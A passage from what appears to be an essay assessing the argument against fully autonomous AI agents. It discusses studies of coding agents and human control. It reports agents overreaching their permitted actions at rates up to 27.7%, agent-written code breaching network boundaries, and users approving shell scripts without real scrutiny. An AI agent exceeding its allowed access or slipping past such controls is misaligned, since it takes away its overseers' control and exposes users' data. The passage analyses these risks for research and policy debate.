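They support the second premise by considering 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They argue that errors accumulate over several steps, that an agent with more access can expose more private data, and that actions which are safe individually may be harmful in combination. These are informed judgements based on earlier research and products, not measurements. The results from Qu and colleagues partly support them, because the agent designed to ask before continuing overreached least. But all four agents could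 run code, and their rates of overreach ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, so the level of autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk.

The third premise is the most important for code actions. Mitchell and colleagues say that at the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create breaches they did not foresee. An operating system or a proxy can still refuse a connection whichever program requests it, but this is a safeguard only while the boundary holds and the permitted connections are harmless. The July attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that a boundary can fail, which makes the premise more persuasive than it was in early 2025.

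The fourth premise is the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues found in their own review that autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient and their results more relevant. Rai's tests also showed measurable benefits from writing code, but nobody has shown how much an agent gains from unrestricted access. The premise is therefore much more convincing as an objection to open access than to writing code.

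Mitchell and colleagues also respond to supporters of full autonomy. Some supporters say it would help us understand human intelligence or make up for human error. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which might be fully autonomous, would help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. They assert this more than they defend it, since they don't show that a system under partial control could deliver the same benefits.

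"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" takes its main example of the value of human control from a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People found the error by comparing separate warning systems. They had independent information and a strong reason to doubt the alarm. A user facing her hundredth request to approve a shell script has neither, so keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee real control.

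A ban on development would also affect research on making these agents safer. Qu and colleagues could compare four coding agents only because developers had built them. A narrower rule would let people build and test code-writing agents but withhold any access that could cause irreversible harm unless a person or an independent system checked the action first. Developers would still have to decide which harms count as irreversible, and the `.env.old` example shows how easily an agent or its operator could get that wrong.
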